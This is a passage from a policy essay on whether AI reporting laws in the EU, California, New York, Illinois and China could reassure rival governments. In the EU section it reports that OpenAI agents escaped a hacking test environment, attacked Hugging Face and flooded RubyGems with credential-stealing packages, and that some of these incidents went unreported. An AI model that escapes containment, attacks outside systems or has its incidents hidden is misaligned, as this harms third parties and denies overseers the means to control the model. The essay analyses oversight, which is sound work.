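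| FRONTIER Act | Not passed, with a rewrite under way | Mostly finished models, with AI-led development added in the rewrite | Partly the public and outside reviewers |

Trump revoked the only measure that required advance notice of training runs. The later measures use different tests for which models count, so officials could not easily combine their records into one series even if all of them produced filings.

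The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress if it does not pass before January, and Trump could veto any version that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports support in both parties for compulsory rules on the most advanced models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

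The election may have made repealing such a law politically riskier. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so he had little reason to fear that his supporters would blame him for doing it. A president who repealed an AI safety law in 2029 might face more public blame, though many of these voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and nearby data centres.

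## The EU's notification duty and whether a foreign recipient makes filings more credible

Most developers covered by the EU's reporting rule are foreign. An American company that plans a large training run and intends to sell the model in Europe must notify the European Commission, a foreign regulator. The Commission has no obvious reason to want an American company to win, so the sceptics' objection that the officials who read the filings have a stake in the outcome seems much weaker. A third country such as China may see it differently, because the EU has its own interests and depends on the United States.

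An earlier example showed why the recipient's interests matter. A government that would announce "nothing worrying" 90% of the time even when it had something to hide could raise a rival's belief only from 30% to about 32%. Suppose the Commission made the announcement instead, and would cover for an American company only 40% of the time. The rival's belief that there was nothing to hide would then rise to

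0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 52%

If the Commission would cover for the company 60% of the time, the figure would be about 42%. A fairly independent recipient could therefore make filings much more credible, but only if it told rivals something about those filings.

Beijing can learn little from the EU's notification rule alone. The United States did not adopt the rule, so it isn't evidence of American restraint. It also reveals less about the EU than a similar American rule would about the US, because it mostly burdens foreign companies and so requires the EU to give up little.

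### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the AI Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can change this threshold as technology improves.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify, starting when the model meets the condition or when the developer learns that it will. Since the developer has to estimate compute before the main run, it should normally know early. Suppose the developer of the invented model finishes its estimate on 1 February and starts the 90-day run on 1 March. Its notice is due by 15 February, about 15 weeks before the run ends. Even if the developer didn't know until the run passed 10^25 FLOP, on about the tenth day,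 the notice would be due two months before the run ended.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require the developer to say where the chips are or what it plans to train next. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to this procedure, so that month's amendments to the Act appear not to have affected it.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it still classifies the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A developer that objects to such a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

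The power to designate models makes the EU rule broader than its American counterparts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can reach smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate an unreported model once it learns of the model. Public estimates such as Epoch AI's could alert it to a model on the market, but they would be less help with one the developer had never announced.

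### What the Commission can publish and share

It is unclear whether the Commission had published its list of systemic-risk models by December 2026. Even if it had, the list would be an imperfect record of large training runs. The Commission could leave out a large model because the developer had persuaded it that the model was safe, or because naming the model would reveal a trade secret. It could also designate a much smaller model as a systemic risk, which would put that model on the list.

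The notifications that officials have publicly confirmed were about hacking incidents, not training compute. On 23 July 2026 a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had sent one, but he would not say what the Commission and the company had discussed, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential information such as trade secrets and source code. Members of the scientific panel have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The Commission could probably still publish the number of notices it received each quarter without breaking this rule. A rival could use that number to judge whether large runs were becoming more common, if developers were reporting them all.

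The Commission may share more with some governments than with others, because Article 78(5) lets it exchange confidential information only with foreign regulators that have signed suitable arrangements. A legal analysis, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, presents such exchanges as a way for American regulators to learn about AI incidents reported in Europe. If the US had such an arrangement and China did not, the Commission could share a filing about a Chinese model with Washington but could not share one about an American model with Beijing. Chinese officials would then have good reason to see the Commission as a possible source of information for the Americans.

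### Safety reports under the Code of Practice

Developers of systemic-risk models also have to assess and reduce the dangers their models pose. On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to help them show that they comply. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

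Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a general plan for managing severe risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Before releasing a model, it also sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and what it has done about them. LawAI notes that the code calls for test results for the model "fully elicited", meaning testers have tried to bring out everything it can do.

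A rival would learn more from these reports than from a compute figure, but the full versions go only to the AI Office. The public can expect summaries at most, without details that would reveal commercial secrets or help someone defeat the safeguards. A foreign laboratory with access to the released model could repeat some of the tests in a summary, but the results would not show what the developer's government meant to do with the model.

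Signing the code could reveal something about a developer because it is voluntary, while every developer above the threshold has to file a notice. But even a reckless company has reasons to sign, since the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will concentrate on checking whether they follow the code. Most of the leading American developers have signed, so a competitor cannot use a signature to tell which of them are careful.

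### Defence, research and models kept inside a company

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security use, so a Chinese official who could read every EU filing would still learn nothing from them about a secret Pentagon project.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, this exclusion does not cover tests under real-world conditions. Developers may also have other duties before release. LawAI cites some lawyers who think the duties apply throughout the development of any model meant for sale in the EU, although the Commission cannot enforce them before the launch. On that view, the early notice under Article 52 is consistent with the rest of the Act.

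It is less clear whether a developer must notify the Commission about a model it uses only inside the company. The Act essentially applies to models on the EU market, though LawAI finds some arguments for a broader reading. Suppose a developer trains the invented model for sale in Europe and a second model, using 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only for its own engineers. If it notifies the Commission only about the first, a rival that somehow read the notice would underestimate the developer's largest run by a factor of about five.

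A rival has reason to worry about internal models because a company could use them to speed up its own research long before outsiders saw the results. These models can also cause problems outside the company, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computer systems, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Hardwareluxx, an agent (an AI model that can take actions by itself) found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents were involved in the incident, 700 of them in the attack.

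OpenAI told the AI Office before it told the public. Whether it had to is less clear. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the definition covers only four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
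- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI considers harm to property the only plausible fit. Legislators wrote the definition for AI products with a particular purpose, such as medical software, before they added the rules on general-purpose models. In that setting, "property" appears to mean physical objects. The attack damaged none, so on this narrow reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

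In its guidelines, the Commission reads the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment. LawAI argues that "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also calls for a report when a model directly or indirectly leads to a serious breach. Neither document binds a court, but both matter because only the Commission enforces these rules.

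Read strictly, the Act might not have covered the internal model mainly responsible for the incident, because OpenAI said that model was "not intended for public release". But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural reason for a duty to report. A useful report on that basis would also have had to describe the internal model's part.

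If the internal model alone had been involved, the AI Office might have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI did not report every incident. The table combines LawAI's account with Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which quotes a Commission spokesperson on the RubyGems case.

| What OpenAI's agents did | Did OpenAI formally report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Yes |
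| Flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages in May 2026 | No |
| Used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum | No |
| Breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026 | OpenAI has not said |

Some of the RubyGems packages tried to steal users' login details, according to LawAI. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" rather narrowly.

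A rival could not safely treat a lack of reports as reassuring under these conditions, because silence is informative only if developers and regulators agree on what developers must report. The duty to notify the Commission of a training run is clearer because it depends on a numerical threshold, but the doubt about internal models affects it too.

The RubyGems case somewhat supports the argument that outsiders can expose a false or missing filing, since independent security researchers revealed the incident about four months after it happened. But exposing a training run that a developer hides in its own data centre would depend much more on the company's staff and suppliers because, unlike an attack on someone else's computers, it has no victim who may notice it.

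### Powers since August 2026 and the first requests

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. It could also remove a model from the European market. Before August it relied on informal talks with companies, which it planned to continue. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown* describes the formal powers as a backup for when talks fail.

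The maximum fine for a developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI that would be slightly under €400 million on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. If the company expected the full fine and could save €20 million by hiding a run, hiding it would be profitable on average only when the chance of being caught was below about 5%. If it expected a tenth of the maximum, that threshold would rise to about 50%. A rival therefore needs to know how large a fine the Commission would actually impose, and it had no past fines to judge from when the first investigations began.

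One of the two groups of formal requests for information that the AI Office sent in August went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These topics did not include the size or timing of the next training run.

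According to Mondaq, the other group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. If the Chinese companies that received requests were asked only about training data, they learned how the AI Office handles copyright but little about how closely it examines the most powerful models.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their models' attacks on other organisations. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. This is some of the best evidence that a foreign recipient will question an American company's account. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act, and outsiders did not know whether the requests were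 ordinary letters or formal decisions.

The companies may contest the office's authority. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports doubts among legal experts about how far the Commission's powers extend when models escape from tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the European market. If the courts agreed, the Commission could investigate an internal model after an accident, but might still have no right to be told about the model beforehand.

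Checking filings also takes staff. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Just before the powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the unit using them had 36 people. The EU announced 38 more staff for the office around the same time. A rival that trusted the Commission's motives could still wonder whether such a small team would catch a missing notice or a false compute figure.

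### Brussels as seen from Beijing

The Commission has some reasons to be stricter with American developers than the US government would be. It has pushed for more European control over technology, which has contributed to tension with the large American AI companies. It does not share the Pentagon's interest in getting the best American models quickly. Chinese officials could reasonably expect it to investigate an accident or a security failure that threatened Europe, whichever company was responsible.

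But an EU official told AFP that the EU's dependence on the United States influences how it enforces the law, ZDFheute reports. Critics fear that American pressure will make the Commission more lenient. A Chinese official might therefore worry less that the Commission wants the developer to win than that it fears angering the developer's government. In the opening example, that worry could raise the official's estimate of how often the Commission would cover for a company from 40% to 60%.

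European developers such as Mistral file with their own region's authority, the European Commission, which wants Europe to have a strong AI industry. The original objection therefore applies almost unchanged for a Chinese or American official watching Mistral.

A foreign recipient may also find it harder to check what it receives. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait months to test the most important models, partly because of this ban, and an EU official acknowledged that it could happen again. In late July, the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test Mythos without endangering essential European infrastructure or revealing sensitive information to the company.

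Washington could impose another such ban during a crisis with China, when Beijing would most want an independent account of what American developers were doing. The Commission could still demand documents from the developers and fine them for false answers, but without access to the models it would be unable to check much of what they wrote.

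## State laws in California, New York and Illinois and what they let outsiders read

Developers send most of their safety reports to Brussels in confidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish safety documents on their websites and that fine the largest companies for lying about catastrophic risk. If outsiders can check some of what a company publishes, and the company can be fined for lying, these documents might reassure a rival in a way that a confidential filing cannot.

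California was the first of the three states to enact its law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer becomes a frontier developer, with duties under the law, when it starts training one. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

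The text of SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not require developers to tell the state or the public that a training run is coming or has begun. If a developer starts a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March and releases the model worldwide on 1 September, the European Commission should hear about the run before it starts. The Californian public may see no document about the model until the day of its release, and that document need not give the compute figure. If the developer kept the model for its own engineers, the public would get no report on it.

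The hypothetical model from the earlier examples would probably fall just below California's threshold. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, which totals 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP for this model. Generating the model's synthetic data took another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it over the threshold if it counted, but the law's definition does not mention synthetic data.

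### What California makes public

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework covers ten subjects, including tests of whether a model is dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

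The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and their results, and explains how much outside evaluators were involved. Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | At all times, with a review every year | Anyone, apart from redactions |
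| Transparency report | On or before a model's release | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Staff of the same office who need to know |

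Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An inspector under a later agreement could compare the two versions, which somewhat supports the view that filings are groundwork for verification. But the duty to keep records covers only the redacted passages, not the transcript of a training run.

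The confidential documents go through a secure portal linked from the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of Cal OES, the governor's Office of Emergency Services. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law. The US government is on the list of those who may receive incident reports, but foreign governments are not. A Chinese official could reasonably assume that Washington, but not Beijing, will learn of a serious incident.

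From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover the summaries of internal use, so a rival might not even learn how many of those the office received.

A report of no incidents would be only mildly reassuring, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. No deaths or injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so California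 would probably count that attack only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes.

### The amendments of September 2025

The bill was stricter until shortly before it passed. A legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that legislators had recently made as of 5 September:

- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models used inside the company, and would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead.
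- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- A requirement for independent audits from 2030 disappeared.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that the bill would have given them.

The first change removed the information a rival would most want, since internal models are the ones that could speed up a company's research without outsiders noticing. Outsiders can still read in the framework how the company plans to manage the risks of such models, but not what it found when it assessed those risks.

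The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to the confidential summaries, partly because hackers or "foreign adversaries" might steal them. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control.

Anthropic supported California's bill, writing in its letter that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A foreign government can therefore infer little about California's willingness to slow its companies down, because the law mostly requires what the leading ones were already doing. Anthropic's other argument, which matters more to competing firms, was that without the law companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Under the law, a developer knows that its competitors cannot quietly stop publishing, so it has one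 less reason to stop publishing too.

The lower penalty weakens that assurance. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping a round of tests it promised. Even if the state always catches it, a $1 million fine would leave it $19 million better off. Under the earlier cap, it would still have been $10 million better off. Fines can add up over several violations, and customers may leave a company that a court has found to be lying. But the fine alone would not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, because it is at most 0.2% of a year's sales. The EU could fine OpenAI several hundred times as much.

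### Reading a framework and a release report

Anthropic's letter gives two examples of the documents that SB 53 requires. One is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how Anthropic assesses and reduces the dangers of its models as their abilities grow. The other is the system card, a long report published with each model that describes the model's "capabilities and limitations". The law lets developers use a system card to publish the information required when they release a model.

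A framework consists mainly of promises and a system card mainly of findings. The table sorts the kinds of statements in these documents by whether a foreign laboratory or a competitor could disprove them.

| What the company states | Could an outsider prove it false? |
|---|---|
| The model's languages and kinds of output | Yes, by using the model |
| The released model refuses dangerous requests | Yes, by getting it to comply |
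| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Sometimes, by getting it to show the ability |
| Outside evaluators tested the model | Yes, if the company names them and they deny it |
| The unreleased weights are secure | Only if a theft comes to light |
| Managers assess the risks before staff use a new model widely | Not without an insider or leaked records |

Most statements that outsiders can test are about a finished product. To test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, they may also need a version without safeguards, which the company probably won't give to a foreign rival. If they can't get a dangerous answer, it may be because of the safeguards or their own lack of skill.

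Repeated tests can still build confidence in a company. Suppose a careful developer's claims survive outside testing 95% of the time and a careless developer's 60% of the time. A competitor that starts with a 30% belief that the developer is careful would raise it to about 40% after one claim survives. After three independent claims survive, its belief would be

(0.30 × 0.95³) / (0.30 × 0.95³ + 0.70 × 0.60³) ≈ 63%

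In practice, a company that exaggerates one result may exaggerate others, so the claims would not be fully independent and the true gain from testing several of them would be smaller. Outsiders cannot carry out such a series of tests on filings that stay with a regulator.

A framework's promises are harder to test but easier to enforce. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes the framework what Fearon called a tying-hands signal. But the developer writes the promises and may change them. For example, a company might promise to stop training any model that passes a certain hacking test. If a model comes close to passing, the company can drop the promise and continue training without being in breach, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A rival would at least get a useful warning within a month, but a competitor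 might respond by lowering its own standards.

A reader in Beijing can also learn little from these documents about what the US government intends, because they describe companies. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. A developer could publish an honest framework and honest system cards while helping the Pentagon with a project that neither mentions.

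### False statements and the people who could expose them

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it could also apply to what a chief executive tells a journalist. But the penalty clause names only large frontier developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it, so a competitor that disproved a claim in a system card would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

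The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, which are common because testers often miss what a model can do, but it also makes lies harder to prove. If a foreign laboratory shows that a model can do something the developer ruled out in its system card, the developer can reply that its tests were reasonable and did not find the ability. The attorney general would then need emails, test logs or a witness to show what the developer knew.

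The witness would most likely be an employee. California's act bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but this new protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) faults the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

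The earlier example of exposure shows what a narrow definition might cost. Twenty people knew of a falsehood, and each had a 3% chance of speaking out in a year. Suppose only five of them have the new protection, and the other 15 feel less safe and have a chance of 0.5%. The chance that at least one speaks out within a year falls from 46% to

1 − 0.97^5 × 0.995^15 ≈ 20%

The real drop may be smaller, because California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach. For those who qualify, the new protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation.

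The act protects employees who make reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention journalists or foreign governments. Their reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. A rival would therefore probably learn the details only through a court case or a leak.

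### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026. Both laws and California's require published frameworks and release reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
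| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

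The shorter deadlines help officials respond to an accident, but they make little difference to a foreign rival that never sees the reports. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The one difference in wording is that a developer in California must say how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York officials may therefore find it easier to challenge a vague framework.

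New York's main addition is a requirement to register each company, though not each training run. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The state office that receives the statement decides what it must contain, so it could perhaps ask about planned runs without a new law. But a two-year renewal would be too slow to keep track of 90-day runs.

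New York's office can also share more than California's can. It may send incident reports and summaries of internal use to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the act's definitions do not limit that phrase to American entities, so in theory it could show a summary to a foreign AI safety institute. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes the more modest step of having states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That could help officials notice when a company gives different accounts to different states, but it would not let foreign rivals read those accounts.

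Illinois's audits come closest to what a rival needs, because an outside auditor checks the company's claims and outsiders can read part of the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the annual audit has no counterpart in California or New York. Developers will have to publish a redacted version of the audit report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and that the report must be published within 30 days.

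An auditor with access to internal records could check the last row of the table, on whether managers assess a model before staff use it widely. Such an audit tests whether the company follows the law and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. An auditor could also approve the procedures for a run ten times larger than the last one without anyone else outside the company learning of the run. The developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

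In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. Auditors who must meet public standards of independence might be more credible abroad than ones a developer picks without such rules.

### Enforcement so far

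By late November 2026, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 seemed to have become public, and California was still settling basic questions about the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists questions about which companies such rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. It describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting government check their claims. It adds that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and a response to AI that automates AI research.

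A lack of cases could mean that every company complies or that nobody is checking. Suppose a strict regulator would have brought a public case in the first year 30% of the time and a lax one 5% of the time. A rival that began by thinking either equally likely would now put the chance of a strict regulator at

(0.50 × 0.70) / (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

A quiet first year should lower a foreign rival's confidence only slightly. A few more such years would lower it further, unless the state gave some other sign that it was checking. The bill's analysts expected enforcement staff to cost the state's justice department at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would pay for only a few people.

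New York has prepared more visibly. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help state officials review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports $55 million in donations and capital for the centre. This is a much larger visible investment than a few lawyers' salaries, though most of it pays for research as well as for checking companies.

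### The threat from Washington

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would override existing and future state rules, as CSIS recounts. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it.

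An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The task force would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides, or preempts, state law. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The FRONTIER Act could be such a law, but its latest version would override only weaker state rules.

Having three state laws offers limited security because one federal law could override them all. If each state independently had a 20% chance of repealing its law in a given year, the chance of all three doing so that year would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of losing all three would be much higher if a federal law overriding them also had a 20% chance of passing. A rival that wants to know how long companies will have to keep publishing should therefore watch Congress more closely than the state capitals.

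The dispute could also affect what a rival believes about the US government. A Chinese official might see Washington's effort to override SB 53 as an objection even to duties that leading US companies say they already meet, which would look more like racing than restraint. But some supporters of strong safety rules would also prefer a single national law. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that the federal government would ideally handle the safety of the most advanced AI. The official would learn more from what Congress put in place of the state laws, especially whether companies still had to publish anything a foreigner could check.

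## China's algorithm registry and whether it covers what rivals fear

A filing can reassure a rival only about the activity it covers. The American, European and Californian rules single out models by training compute, so they at least apply to the kind of project that worries foreign governments. China has made companies file information about their algorithms since 2022, before any of those rules existed, but it created its registry out of concern about what people in China see and read online. A small company that offers a chatbot to the public has to file, while a laboratory that trains an enormous model only for its own researchers does not.

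### From news feeds to chatbots

The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting, and the rules took effect in March 2022. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the rules as mainly about the spread of information, though they also dealt with matters such as dispatching software that put delivery drivers in danger.

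Article 24 gave companies ten working days after launching a service to file its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text they proposed to make public. The duty applied only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could influence what people think or bring people together to act.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). They extended the duty to software that generates text, voices, images or video, and to companies that supply such technology. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business customers, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024),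 the two sets of rules together created and shaped the registry.

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, required companies to follow the 2022 filing procedure and carry out a security assessment, but again only if their service could sway or mobilise the public. Regulators therefore applied a test designed for news feeds to the country's most capable AI models.

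That test does not depend on how much computing a model needed. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the public records, mentions a filed algorithm that makes product pictures for online shops. Qian notes in *China's AI Landscape* that the system leaves out AI that companies use internally, non-public research such as military work, and services that Chinese companies run abroad. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of which had completed a filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise suggests that some of these institutions may never have filed because they never meant to put their models online.

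### How a company files

Officially there is one procedure, but Chinese lawyers speak of a "dual registration system". Bit Wise interviewed several of them between April and June 2024 and pieced together how it worked for a public chatbot:

1. The company files its algorithm through the CAC's online registry. The lawyers considered this step easy and largely a formality.
2. It then makes a second filing, for the model itself, with the CAC's provincial office. It submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
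3. It gives officials test accounts so that they can question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they try again.
4. Once the central CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it, and the central office later adds it to a national list.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial officials tested models themselves or only forwarded the papers to Beijing. Some had heard that the CAC hired outside agencies for the tests. It was also unclear whether companies started the second filing or waited for officials to ask for it.

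An application that only uses a model someone else has already filed can register through a shorter process with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts filings and registrations separately. The table compares its totals with those for the end of 2025 in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

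| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services filed nationally | 748 | 1,245 |
| Applications registered locally | 435 | 955 |

The older algorithm registry is larger. Trivium China counted 3,234 entries for synthetic content in it in April 2025. By November, Qian had more than 6,000 records from the two systems combined. The newer system still had fewer than 1,200 at the end of the year, so at least 4,800 of Qian's records must have come from the older one. Neither count includes recommendation algorithms.

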